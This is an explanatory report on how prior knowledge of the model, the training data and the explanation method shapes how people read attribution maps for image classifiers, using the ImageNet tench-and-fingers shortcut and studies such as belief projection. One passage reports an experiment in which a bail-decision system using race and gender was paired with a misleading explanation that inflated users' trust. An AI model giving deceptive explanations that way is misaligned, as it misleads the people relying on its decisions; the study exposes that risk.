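# How prior knowledge of the model, the data and the explanation method affects the reading of attribution maps

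## What does a reader need to know to interpret an attribution map?

An attribution map is an image that shows how much each part of an input contributed to a machine-learning model's output. Researchers often use these maps to explain image classifiers, which take a picture and return a score for each class, such as "flamingo" or "tench", on a fixed list. The map is usually a heatmap laid over the picture, with the strongest colours where the contribution was largest. Some authors call it a saliency map. The algorithm that computes it is called an explanation method.

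An image classifier learns from a training set, a large collection of labelled images. ImageNet, a widely used example, has 1,000 classes ranging from household objects to particular animals. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until its scores agree with the labels. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual setup, in which each label applies to the whole image and nobody marks which pixels show the object. A network can therefore reduce its errors by using anything in the images that tends to accompany the label, such as the animal, the water behind it, or the person holding it.

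Experiments with human readers often use four explanation methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP; Bach and colleagues) passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, keeping the total constant, until every pixel holds a positive or negative share. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of that name, which weights the activity in a late layer of the network by its influence on the class score to produce a coarse map of the regions that raise the score. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), greys out random combinations of image patches, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model that gives each patch a weight. Integrated Gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), adds up the output's sensitivity to each pixel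 along a gradual path from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual picture.

All four produce numbers for pixels or regions, which software then turns into colours. None gives a reason in words. In a photograph of a cat and a dog used by Selvaraju and colleagues, the map for the class "tiger cat" covers the cat but is too coarse to show why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. The viewer has to supply the reason, such as the cat's stripes. Ribeiro and colleagues also rely on viewers' knowledge. They argue that people usually have prior knowledge of the application and can use it to accept or reject a prediction once they understand the reasoning behind it.

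### The CUE model

In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) describe the steps a person might take from seeing the colours in an attribution map to drawing a conclusion. They adapted their model, CUE (Cognitive Understanding of Explanations), from research on how people read charts. It covers any explanation a person can see, including text and diagrams.

An explanation method first generates an output, and a designer chooses how to display it. The reader comes to the display with goals for the explanation, such as finding out whether a prediction is accurate or how to improve the model, and goals for the work, such as being quick or careful. These goals direct the reader's attention to some features of the display over others. Understanding then proceeds in three steps, and CUE pairs each with a property of the explanation that makes the step easier or harder.

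| Step in the reader | Matching property of the explanation | Easy case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: picking out the visible elements | Legibility | A heatmap in contrasting red and blue with sharp boundaries | A heatmap in overlapping pastels, such as yellow on white |
| Comprehension: working out what the display conveys | Readability | A decision tree with at most five layers | A decision tree with more than twenty nested branches |
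| Interpretation: drawing a conclusion about the model | Interpretability | For a refused loan, the amount by which the applicant's income fell short | A remark that the output reflects patterns in the input |

A designer can change the properties of the explanation, but the reader carries out the steps mentally, and what the reader already knows affects them.

To understand an attribution map, a reader needs visualization knowledge, meaning familiarity with the conventions of the display. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, uses LRP maps in which red pixels favour the class and blue pixels count against it. The opening figure of Selvaraju and colleagues uses two different colour codes. Red stands for a high class score in its Grad-CAM maps, but blue marks the evidence for the class in its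 maps from an older technique that covers up parts of the image. A reader who assumes that red marks the evidence throughout the figure will read the older technique's maps backwards.

CUE assumes that the interpretation step depends on domain knowledge, which it defines broadly as knowledge of the explanation's algorithm, the model, the data and whatever else the interpretation requires. Labarta and colleagues tested CUE on 455 people but varied only the colours of the heatmaps, so their results don't show whether domain knowledge helps or how much it matters. They also acknowledge that CUE's fixed order of steps is a simplification, since people may go back and forth between steps or guess. If so, domain knowledge might affect earlier steps than CUE assumes. For example, someone who expects to find a fish may search the colours for one from the first glance.

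### Four kinds of domain knowledge

"Domain knowledge" in this broad sense combines things that different people know, so it helps to separate knowledge of the model, the dataset, the explanation method and the subject. An example from the CUE paper shows why. The paper describes a reader looking at an LRP map for an ImageNet photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish. A prominent red region in the centre draws the reader's attention. Familiarity with heatmaps allows the reader to make sense of the highlighting, and knowledge of the model, the dataset and the explanation method then leads to an interpretation. The paper does not specify that interpretation, which depends on what the red region covers and on who is reading the map.

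At least one kind of ImageNet classifier uses an angler's fingers as evidence for tench, a kind of fish. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built BagNet, a network that separately scores small square patches of an image, at most 33 pixels wide, and averages the scores. Since nothing else enters the decision, the heatmap of patch scores shows precisely where the evidence came from. They ran BagNets over ImageNet's validation images and collected the patches with the most evidence for each class. For tench, these were often fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the photographs typically hold the fish up like a trophy.

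*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) supports the finding with a different method, which alters images to make a classifier assign them to a chosen class. When that class was tench, human fingers and even faces appeared in some of the altered images.

The fingers are a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. A reader with dataset knowledge knows what the training images contain, including their accidental regularities. She remembers that many of the tench photographs show anglers holding the fish, so she suspects that the network is using a shortcut and predicting "tench" from the hand. Another reader, who has never looked at the training set, sees a fish in the photograph, the prediction "tench" and a patch of red on somebody's hand. He may well think that the map is broken.

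His conclusion has some basis. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that would separate a faulty model from a faulty attribution method, which is partly why they turned to mathematical axioms. But the two readings lead to different next steps. She would look for photographs of tench without people, while he would try a different explanation method and, if that one also highlighted the hand, might give up on maps.

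They are judging different properties, faithfulness and alignment. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used. Alignment is how closely the highlighted regions match what a knowledgeable person would consider relevant. The finger map may be faithful even though its alignment is certainly low. A reader who rejects every poorly aligned map will also reject the ones that expose a fault in the model.

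Model knowledge means knowing how classifiers of this type work, or how this particular one behaves. Knowing how they work in general makes the finger map less strange. Brendel and Bethge scrambled images into textures, which destroyed much of their overall shape. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while humans found the scrambled images far harder. Someone who knows that a standard network like VGG-16 can classify images this well without whole shapes will not expect the red region to trace the outline of a fish.

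Knowing how a particular model behaves can correct a suspicion raised by the dataset. Earlier work had concluded that one ImageNet classifier relied on hands to detect tench, which implies that it should do badly on tench without people. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) tested this on photographs from a web search, 40 of each kind. The classifier recognised all 40 tench in people's hands, 39 of 40 in nets and 35 of 40 under water. The earlier conclusion was therefore too broad, since the model usually recognised tench without hands in the picture. It did worst on underwater scenes, but the samples are small and the gap between hands and underwater is only five photographs.

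The tench example does not carry over unchanged to newer systems. *SpurLens* (2025) used GPT-4 to propose possible spurious cues, then tested five models that process both images and text. The cues with the largest measured effect for tench were nets, docks, reeds and fishing rods. These still come from angling, so a reader who knows such photographs would have a fair idea of where to look, while one who had memorised "tench means fingers" would look in the wrong place.

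Method knowledge means knowing what the explanation method computes and where it misleads. If the finger map came from Grad-CAM applied to VGG-16, it is a 14 by 14 grid of values enlarged to the size of the photograph. At that resolution, a red blob over the fingers probably covers some of the fish too, so a reader who knows this will hesitate to conclude that the model relied on the hand. LIME gives each patch of the image a single weight, so its map raises a similar doubt when one patch contains both a thumb and a fin. LRP gives every pixel its own value, so its map can separate skin from scales, but that separation may not be faithful to the model.

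Subject knowledge means knowing the things pictured, as a radiologist knows chest X-rays. For the tench, it would include the features that distinguish this fish from its relatives. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues, 2024) used ImageNet pictures in an experiment on the assumption that most people are natural experts in everyday objects, but some participants said they had never seen some of the fruits and animals before. The paper also mentions dog breeds, where a layperson may not know which anatomical details matter. Subject knowledge helps little with the finger map, however. Anyone can tell a hand from a fish, and a fish biologist who has never browsed ImageNet has no special insight into why the hand is red. Subject knowledge would matter more if the map highlighted a fin and the reader had to judge whether that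 fin distinguishes a tench from a carp.

Job titles are a poor guide to what readers know. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to sorting people into experts and novices, or into roles such as model builder and model consumer. Their framework distinguishes formal knowledge, which comes from prolonged education; instrumental knowledge, which is practical skill with tools; and personal knowledge, which comes from lived experience. Each can apply to machine learning, to the field the data come from, or to the wider social setting. An angler who knows nothing about neural networks may have posed with a fish many times, and so guess that many fish photos in the dataset also show the person holding the fish. A machine-learning engineer could easily miss this. Doctors and engineers differ in several kinds of knowledge at once, so when a study finds a difference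 between the two groups, that difference does not show which kind of knowledge produced it.

### Tasks and measures in experiments

Researchers cannot observe an interpretation directly, so they give participants a task that a good interpretation should help with, then score the answers or ask participants how they felt about them. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of such studies, sorts them into four groups by objective, including understanding and usability. The choice of task matters because each task requires different knowledge.

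One common task is to judge whether a prediction is correct. In a 2024 experiment by Labarta and colleagues, 139 people each judged whether a model had classified 24 images correctly. They saw each image, its true label and the output of one explanation method, but not the model's prediction. One participant complained that this was hard without knowing whether the model had been trained on the class, which is knowledge about the dataset. The researchers were concerned that if participants were told which classes were in the training data, they might lean towards "yes" for all of them.

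*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) uses two tasks. In the agreement task, participants see one prediction with its explanation and rate how confident they are that the prediction is right. In the distinction task, they see four predictions for the same image, each with its own explanation, and try to pick the correct one. They succeeded only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

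Kim and colleagues also tried to exclude prior knowledge. They used bird species that non-experts find hard to tell apart, and they hid the class names because people could otherwise choose the right name without consulting the explanation. This is sensible for comparing explanation methods, but the results only show how well people do with a map and little other information, not how well they could do if they knew more.

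In a different task, participants predict what the classifier will output for a new image, whether or not that output is correct. The woman who suspects a shortcut in the tench example might predict "tench" for a photograph of someone holding a perch. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran an online study of this task with LRP maps. The maps helped participants learn about some image features the network was sensitive to, but gave very limited help in predicting its output for new images. In a related design that Kim and colleagues describe, participants first study example predictions with their explanations, then predict the output for new images without explanations. Such tasks test whether people have learned about the model from the maps, so what they already knew about it can directly affect their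 scores.

In other studies, participants judge the whole model by saying whether they would recommend it or by choosing the best of several. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once in use. The finger map shows how one kind of trust can be justified without the other, since the network may be right about every angler's photograph and still be a poor choice for an underwater camera. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants choose the most accurate of three classifiers. All three make the same decisions on five images, and only the explanations differ.

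For that test, however, the researchers selected images where the more accurate models had the more reasonable-looking explanations. Participants can therefore succeed by preferring explanations that look reasonable. The test cannot show what people would do with an accurate model whose maps look odd, or with a bad model whose maps look fine.

Finally, participants may classify the image themselves with the AI's help, as a doctor does when reading a scan alongside a program's suggestion. They are scored on the accuracy of their final label. This task is the closest to practical use, but it also makes the effect of the map hardest to separate from subject knowledge, because a good radiologist may reach the right diagnosis without looking at the map. A fair test compares people of similar skill with and without the map.

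For judgements of correctness, the basic measure is decision accuracy, the share of a participant's judgements that are right. Two further measures split it up. Sensitivity is the share of correct model predictions that participants accept, and specificity is the share of wrong ones that they reject. Let TP be the number of correct predictions accepted, FN the correct ones rejected, TN the wrong ones rejected and FP the wrong ones accepted. Then:

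- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
- sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)
- specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

When half of the predictions are correct, as in the 2024 study, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Someone who accepts every prediction has a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and an accuracy of 0.5, the same accuracy as someone who flips a coin.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether readers are too quick to accept a model's predictions or too quick to reject them. In the 2024 study, participants' accuracy was 0.603 with Grad-CAM maps and 0.558 with maps from SHAP, another explanation method. But with Grad-CAM they accepted 78% of the correct predictions and rejected only 42% of the wrong ones, while with SHAP they accepted 34% of the correct ones and rejected 78% of the wrong ones.

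The measures can also mark down participants who have understood something about the model. A participant may see the red fingers, recognise a shortcut and answer that the prediction must be wrong. The model did use a shortcut, but if the photograph does show a tench, the prediction was correct and the answer lowers the participant's measured sensitivity. Labarta and colleagues raise this problem using a horse picture that a classifier had labelled correctly because of a photographer's tag in the corner. They could not rule out such cases in their own data because no list of known biases existed for the networks they used.

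Confidence and trust are usually self-reported, and both words have more than one meaning. Confidence may be how sure participants are of their own answer or, as in the agreement task, of the model's. Trust may be a rating on a scale or the act of following the model's advice. An increase in either is an improvement only if the model is reliable enough to justify it. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* that explanations can affect trust for better or worse, and participants in the study by Kim and colleagues found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

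The 2024 paper summarises a starker case from outside image classification, an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani. They built a system that made bail decisions using prohibited features such as race and gender, and paired it with a misleading explanation that listed acceptable ones, such as prior jail terms. The 41 participants were 9.8 times more likely to trust the system with this explanation than without it, although its decisions were the same.

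## How do prior beliefs combine with what the map shows?

In the CUE model, domain knowledge matters only in the last step, when the reader draws a conclusion. Experiments with weather maps suggest that it has an effect earlier, because people look at different parts of a display once they know what is relevant. Two later theories address how a reader's beliefs combine with the map. One describes how people use a map to guess an AI's answer, and the other describes what even a perfectly rational reader could not learn from it.

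### Knowledge and attention

In *Influences of Knowledge on Eye Fixations While Interpreting Weather Maps*, Canham and Hegarty (2004) tracked the eye movements of 16 novices. Each weather map had an arrow inside a circle, and participants judged whether the arrow showed the correct wind direction there. They judged 30 maps, took a short lesson on how air moves near the ground, and then judged another 30. Wind direction depends on air pressure, so the nearest pressure system was relevant to the task and the temperature scale was not.

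Participants judged the wind much more accurately after the lesson (p < 0.001). They also spent more time looking at the pressure system and less time looking at the temperature scale (p = 0.038 for each). The two eye-movement results have identical statistics in the paper, so one may be a misprint. Everyone took the lesson, so practice on the first 30 maps could explain some of the improvement.

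*Thinking About the Weather* (Hegarty, Canham and Fabrikant, 2010) reports three further experiments that again tested people before and after they learned the relevant meteorology, but also varied how strongly different information stood out. The team redesigned the maps by muting the temperature colours and emphasising the pressure systems, repeating the process until a computer model of visual salience picked out the arrow and the pressure systems as the most prominent regions (Hegarty, 2011).

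Before the lesson, the design of the map made no difference to accuracy. Afterwards, people were more accurate with maps that made the relevant information stand out, so the better design helped only people who knew how to use the information. Eye movements depended mainly on the task and the viewer's knowledge, and did not closely follow the effects of design on accuracy. Hegarty and colleagues suggest that a good design also makes the relevant features easier to process once the viewer is looking at them.

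None of these experiments used attribution maps, which differ from weather maps in an important way. The designer of a weather map knows which information answers the viewer's question and can emphasise it, whereas the highlighting on an attribution map has to follow the model. Someone who suspects that a network recognises tench by the angler's fingers may look at the hand first and then check how far the colour extends onto the fish, while someone without that suspicion may look mainly at the fish. If the weather-map results carry over, these two readers will have taken in different parts of the same map before either reaches a conclusion.

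Attention can also influence reasoning. Hegarty describes a study by Grant and Spivey in which people looked at a diagram while trying to solve a classic puzzle about treating a tumour. Those who solved it looked more often at the outline of the body, and more people solved it when the researchers animated that outline to make it more noticeable. A bright patch on an attribution map could similarly lead a reader towards an idea, whether or not the idea is correct.

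### Belief projection

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose that before people see any map, they assume the AI sees and decides as they would. They call this belief projection. They base it on psychological research showing that people tend to assume someone else resembles them when they know nothing about that person's preferences, and that people treat computers as social agents, even attributing personalities to them. Someone who sees a tench in a photograph will therefore expect the classifier to answer "tench".

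An attribution map can change that expectation. According to the theory, the reader compares the AI's map with the maps they would have drawn to justify each possible answer. If the AI's map looks more like the one they would have drawn for "goldfish", they become more inclined to think the AI answered "goldfish".

Yang and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Let x be the image, e the map and c a class. The reader's belief that the AI chose c is then:

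P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

The prior, P(c | x), is how likely the reader thought the answer c was before seeing the map. The likelihood, p(e | c, x), is how likely the reader would be to give this map as their own explanation for c. The sum in the denominator runs over all the classes being considered and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The likelihood depends on how similar the two maps are:

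p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − sim)]

Here sim is the similarity between the displayed map and the one the reader would have drawn for c. It is 1 when the highlighting follows the same pattern in both maps and 0 when it does not overlap. The parameter λ sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps diverge. Yang and colleagues took the exponential form from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that people's tendency to generalise from one thing to another falls roughly exponentially as the two become less similar.

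For similarity, they use the cosine measure:

sim = Σ eᵢdᵢ / (√Σ eᵢ² × √Σ dᵢ²)

In this formula, eᵢ is the strength of pixel i in the displayed map and dᵢ is its strength in the reader's own map. The numerator is large when both maps highlight the same pixels. The denominator corrects for overall strength, so doubling every value in one map does not change the result.

With only two classes, the λ in front of the exponential cancels and the rule becomes simpler:

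odds after the map = odds before the map × exp[λ(sim₁ − sim₂)]

Only the difference between the two similarities matters, so a map has no effect if it fits what the reader expected for both classes equally well or looks nothing like either.

### The experiment

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs. ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet network, had labelled 30 of them correctly and 59 wrongly. For each photograph, participants saw two labels and chose the one they thought the AI had given. One was always the true label, and the other was the AI's wrong answer or, if the AI had been right, a class it often confuses with the true one.

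A control group of 41 people saw only the photographs and labels, while 46 others also saw an attribution map. To make each map, the researchers covered the photograph with 1,000 random smooth masks and averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that left the network confident in its answer.

Separate groups supplied the expected maps. For the true labels, 65 people drew around the named object. For the alternative labels, 72 people drew around the regions they believed "the robot" had attended to. Each expected map was the average of the drawings for that image and label.

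Without a map, participants chose the true label 73% of the time, although the AI had been right on only 34% of the photographs. Yang and colleagues consider this consistent with belief projection, since people find such photographs easy to classify. But participants may have assumed that the AI was accurate without imagining that it sees as they do. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing participants the true labels of images they had just misclassified. Only people who project their own beliefs should then expect the AI to have made the same mistake.

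The main measure was fidelity, the share of participants' guesses that matched the AI's answer. (It describes the reader, whereas faithfulness describes the explanation.) The coefficients in the paper imply these averages:

| | Fidelity without a map | Fidelity with a map |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong (59 images) | 33% | 47% |
| AI right (30 images) | 86% | 83% |

The maps raised fidelity by 14 percentage points when the AI was wrong (β = 0.14) but lowered it by about 3 points when the AI was right (interaction −0.17). This fits the theory. People who expect the AI to agree with them already guess its answer when it is right, so the map adds little, and an odd-looking one may mislead them. When the AI is wrong, their expectation is wrong too, and a strange map can alert them. Even with maps, participants identified the AI's wrong answers less than half the time, which is worse than random guessing.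 On 33 of the 89 images, fidelity was lower in the group with maps, although some of those differences may be due to chance.

The same pattern appears in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies of attribution maps. In tasks about the AI, such as predicting its answer, maps usually helped only when the AI was wrong. When people had to classify the image themselves, maps usually helped only when the AI was right. Belief projection could explain the pattern in tasks about the AI, but the theory does not cover people's own classifications.

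Yang and colleagues then checked whether the equations could predict the responses to individual images. They used the control group's answers as the prior and the averaged drawings as the expected maps, and fitted λ to the data. Across images, the predicted and actual fidelity had a rank correlation of 0.86. This correlation is high, but it doesn't measure how much the comparison between maps contributed, because the prediction also includes the control group's answers to the same images, which already varied greatly from one image to the next.

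Comparing the full theory with a prior-only version, which ignores the maps, is more informative. The researchers fitted λ on 88 images, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this for every image. The full theory's mean squared error was 0.014 lower than the prior-only version's (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.024). The paper also reports that maps changed fidelity by 8 points on average (standard deviation 17), which implies a mean squared error of about 0.035 for the prior-only version. Comparing the displayed map with people's drawings therefore removed roughly two fifths of the error. Some of the remaining error must be noise, since each group had fewer than 50 people.

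The full theory also did better than a version that added up the differences between individual pixels, but only by 0.005. It did better by 0.015 than a version in which likelihood did not steadily increase with similarity. These results support the idea that people compare a map with their own expectations, but they give less reason to prefer the cosine measure.

The theory also improved on earlier work by the same three researchers and two colleagues. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (*Scientific Reports*, 2021) used a neural network to stand in for the human reader. Yang and colleagues themselves report that the network's predictions broadly matched people's judgements but correlated with them only weakly. The later theory spells out how the reader makes the comparison, so other researchers can test each part of it.

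However, the drawings show little about the role of knowledge. The researchers averaged them, so the theory assumes that everyone expects the same maps. They also excluded people whose drawings differed greatly, on average, from the group's, because attentive participants usually agreed about which regions mattered. This removed 95 of the 160 people who drew around the true objects. Many were probably careless, but someone who knew ImageNet well and kept circling hands, water and other accidental cues would have looked careless too. The instructions for the true label also asked people only to enclose the object, so for "tench" they would have drawn around the fish even if they expected the AI to use the fingers.

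### An example with tench and goldfish

The equations can still show how knowledge might matter if each reader has their own prior and expected maps. Yang and colleagues did not measure what individual participants knew, so the example in this section is this report's own extension of the theory, and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose an AI has labelled a photograph either "tench" or "goldfish", and the map highlights the fingers holding the fish. Let λ be 4 for every reader.

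| What the reader expects | Similarity to expected tench map | Similarity to expected goldfish map | Belief in "tench" before the map | Belief in "tench" after the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fish itself, for either label | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Fingers for tench | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| Fingers for tench, but thinks "goldfish" more likely | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.73 |
| Fingers for goldfish, by mistake | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

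For a reader who expects fingers for tench, the map multiplies the odds by exp[4 × (0.8 − 0.2)], or about 11. If the reader starts at even odds, they become 11 to 1, a probability of about 0.92. If the reader starts at a probability of 0.2, odds of 1 to 4 become 11 to 4, a probability of about 0.73. A reader who expects the map to highlight the fish whichever label the AI chose learns nothing from it about that choice.

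The last row shows that the theory applies to false beliefs as well as true ones. Someone who misremembers the training photographs will be just as sure as someone who remembers them correctly, but will reach the wrong answer.

Different kinds of domain knowledge would affect different parts of the calculation. Knowing the dataset changes which map the reader expects for each label. Knowing how the classifier behaves can change the prior, for instance if the reader knows that it often calls a tench a goldfish. Subject knowledge could affect both, because a person who has never seen either fish has little knowledge to project onto the AI and only a vague idea of what each map should look like.

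It is less clear how knowledge of the explanation method fits into this model. A reader who knows that Grad-CAM maps are coarse might treat an imperfect match as weaker evidence, which would correspond to a lower λ. With λ at 1, a reader who expects fingers for tench would move only from 0.5 to about 0.65. Yang and colleagues used a single λ for everyone, so their data cannot show whether readers who know the method do this.

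The example also overstates the effect of a typical map. In the experiment, maps raised average fidelity on the AI's mistakes from 33% to 47%. For a single reader, that change would multiply the odds by about 1.8, compared with 11 in the example.

The table omits an important reaction. The reader who expects the fish to light up may conclude from the highlighted fingers that the map is broken. In the theory, he can only choose between labels, so his belief stays at 0.5 however surprised he is. A fuller version would include the possibility that the map is unrelated to the network's decision. A map that matched neither expectation would then make that possibility more likely.

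The similarity measure also leaves out what the reader thinks is in the bright regions, because it compares only where two maps are bright. If someone would highlight the same part of a cat for "tabby" because of its fur and for "tiger cat" because of its stripes, the theory treats the two expectations as identical. The measure also compares every pixel of the two maps, as if the reader had taken in all of both. The weather-map experiments suggest that people look selectively and that their knowledge affects what they look at.

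### What a map cannot add without human intuitions

Yang and colleagues try to predict what people actually infer. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, ask instead what a perfectly rational person could learn from an explanation. They distinguish three things that someone might understand:

- The task decision boundary, f, gives the correct label for each input.
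- The model decision boundary, g, gives the model's label for each input.
- The model error, z, is 1 when f and g give different labels and 0 when they agree.

For the angler's photograph, these are whether the fish is a tench (f), what the network will call it (g), and whether the network is wrong (z). Chen and colleagues found that the quantitative measures of understanding in 32 earlier studies all related to at least one of the three. Classifying the image with the AI's help tests f, predicting the classifier's output tests g, and judging whether its prediction is correct tests z.

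A person forms their own approximation of each using what Chen and colleagues call task-specific intuitions, such as knowing where the prostate is when reading a cancer scan or believing that older people are less likely to reoffend. These intuitions can be wrong. The term does not cover general abilities such as telling colours apart, so it excludes most visualization knowledge.

LIME, LRP and similar methods compute explanations from the model and the input, without using the correct answer. An explanation can help someone guess the model's prediction when it is hidden, because both come from the same model.

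Once people can see the model's prediction, they only have to judge whether it is right. In some tasks, such as recognising everyday objects, they already know the correct label and can spot an error without any explanation. In others, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, they do not know the correct answer. If they also have no intuitions about the task, they cannot check the explanation against anything, so their best policy is to accept the prediction. The explanation then cannot improve their understanding of the task or of the model's errors beyond what the prediction provides.

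A person without relevant intuitions therefore cannot work with the AI to outperform both the AI alone and people alone. The formal proof uses a causal diagram to show that, given the input and the model, the explanation is statistically independent of the true label.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who understands no human language and has to sort texts by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with the sports category. But the alien doesn't know what basketball is, so it cannot tell whether the association makes sense or is a mistake.

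An explanation can help human readers do better by letting them use what they already know. They may recognise that a highlighted feature should not matter, such as race in a prediction about reoffending. Or they may accept that the feature matters but see that its effect is in the wrong direction, as when a model predicts reoffending because someone is well educated. An explanation can also teach them something they can use in later cases.

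In the paper's dataset of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" is a useful clue to whether a review is fake. Paid writers had invented reviews of Chicago hotels, and people who make up a review tend to leave out specific details such as the street or neighbourhood. Most people would think the word is irrelevant, so they might wrongly distrust a prediction based on it.

The proof also assumes that the model's label is the best prediction it can give. Under this assumption, a map cannot reveal a better label, but the model can still be more or less certain of the label it gives. Suppose a reader knows that a network's maps are usually scattered when it is unsure. She could trust a prediction with a scattered map less than one with a compact map, even if she knew nothing about fish. In a yes-or-no task she might still do best to accept both predictions, but her confidence would track the model's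 errors more closely. Chen and colleagues' definition of intuitions focuses on the task and does not clearly include this kind of knowledge, which is about how models and maps behave.

### Chen and colleagues' experiment

To study intuitions directly, Chen and colleagues asked 242 people to decide whether someone earned more or less than $50,000 a year. Participants saw the person's age and education, a prediction presented as an AI's, and an explanation that highlighted one of the two features. The researchers wrote the predictions and explanations themselves, without using a real AI, to control how well they fitted people's intuitions.

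Chen and colleagues replaced "age" and "education" with "feature A" and "feature B" for 106 of the participants, to remove any intuitions about them. These participants agreed with 71% of the predictions, compared with 54% among the 136 who saw the real names. The researchers conclude that people without intuitions tend to rely on the AI.

Seventy of the 136 people believed both that education matters more than age and that income rises with each. Every profile combined a high value on one feature with a low value on the other. The table shows how often these 70 agreed with each kind of prediction. It uses a 25-year-old with a master's degree as an example, but the figures also include the reverse case, an older person with only a middle-school education.

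| Prediction | Highlighted feature | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| More than $50,000 | Education | 91% |
| More than $50,000 | Age | 84% |
| Less than $50,000 | Age | 25% |
| Less than $50,000 | Education | 22% |

Chen and colleagues point out that only the top two rows isolate the effect of the explanation, because the prediction is the same in both. Age would be an odd reason to expect a high income from someone so young, and highlighting education instead raised agreement by 7 percentage points (p = 0.017). Changing the prediction while highlighting the same feature changed agreement by 59 to 69 points. Participants apparently judged the AI mainly by whether its answer matched their own and gave its reasons much less weight. In Yang and colleagues' theory, this would be a strong prior that the explanation could shift only slightly.

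The table also casts doubt on the conclusion about people without intuitions. Half of the predictions were designed to go against what most people would expect, which kept agreement low among those who saw the real feature names. When the prediction matched their expectations, these 70 participants agreed with it about 87% of the time, more often than the people who saw only "feature A" and "feature B". If the fictional AI had made fewer surprising predictions, people with intuitions might have appeared to rely on it more.

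Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not directly test their theorems. It measured agreement without correct answers to compare against, so it could not show whether people understood the AI's errors. It also did not use images, where a highlighted patch may cover several features at once.

The two theories seem to disagree about a reader who has no idea what map to expect. In Yang and colleagues' theory, the reader learns nothing about the AI's answer, because the map fits every label equally well. According to Chen and colleagues, the map can still improve the reader's understanding of the model. But their theorem concerns the information available to a perfectly rational reader, who still has to know how to decode it. The alien learns that "basketball" goes with sports only by seeing the highlighted word together with the category, and can then use the word to guess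 a prediction it has not seen.

In the same way, someone who has seen twenty maps with highlighted fingers and the label "tench" will probably expect fingers the next time. Yang and colleagues model each image separately, which leaves out this kind of learning, although their participants saw 89 images one after another. Chen and colleagues allow explanations to change a reader's intuitions over time, but do not model how quickly this happens or how often the reader learns the wrong lesson.

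## Do people who know machine learning, or the particular model, read the maps more accurately?

Knowledge of models can come from general experience with machine learning or from familiarity with one particular model. An engineer who has trained dozens of classifiers may never have seen the one whose maps they are reading, while a fisheries inspector who has watched that classifier label thousands of photographs may not know how a neural network works.

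Researchers cannot teach general machine learning experience during a short experiment, so they compare people who already have it with people who don't, and those groups differ in other ways too. Familiarity with a particular model is easier to provide, because participants can study examples of its predictions before the test. But in most such experiments, everyone studies the same examples and only the maps differ between groups, so these experiments test the effect of the maps more than the effect of familiarity.

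### General experience with machine learning

Labarta and colleagues asked most of their 139 participants how long they had worked with machine learning. Each participant judged four images for each of six types of explanation. Five types were attribution maps, and the sixth was a set of confidence scores showing how strongly the model favoured each of its top three choices.

| Explanation | Decision accuracy |
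|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 0.698 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.603 |
| LRP | 0.583 |
| SHAP | 0.558 |
| LIME | 0.545 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.532 |

Guessing would give 0.5, so the maps helped little. People did best with the plain numbers. Experience with machine learning had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. In feedback to Labarta and colleagues, even people with a background in the field said they sometimes found it hard to decide.

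This is weak evidence that experience doesn't matter, because few participants had much of it. Sixty-five had none, 33 had less than a year, 26 had between one and three years, and only 12 had three years or more. A standard formula gives the smallest difference that a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level:

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and d is the difference between their averages, measured in standard deviations of the participants' scores. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For the 12 most experienced participants and the 65 with no experience:

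d = 2.80 × √(1/12 + 1/65) ≈ 0.88

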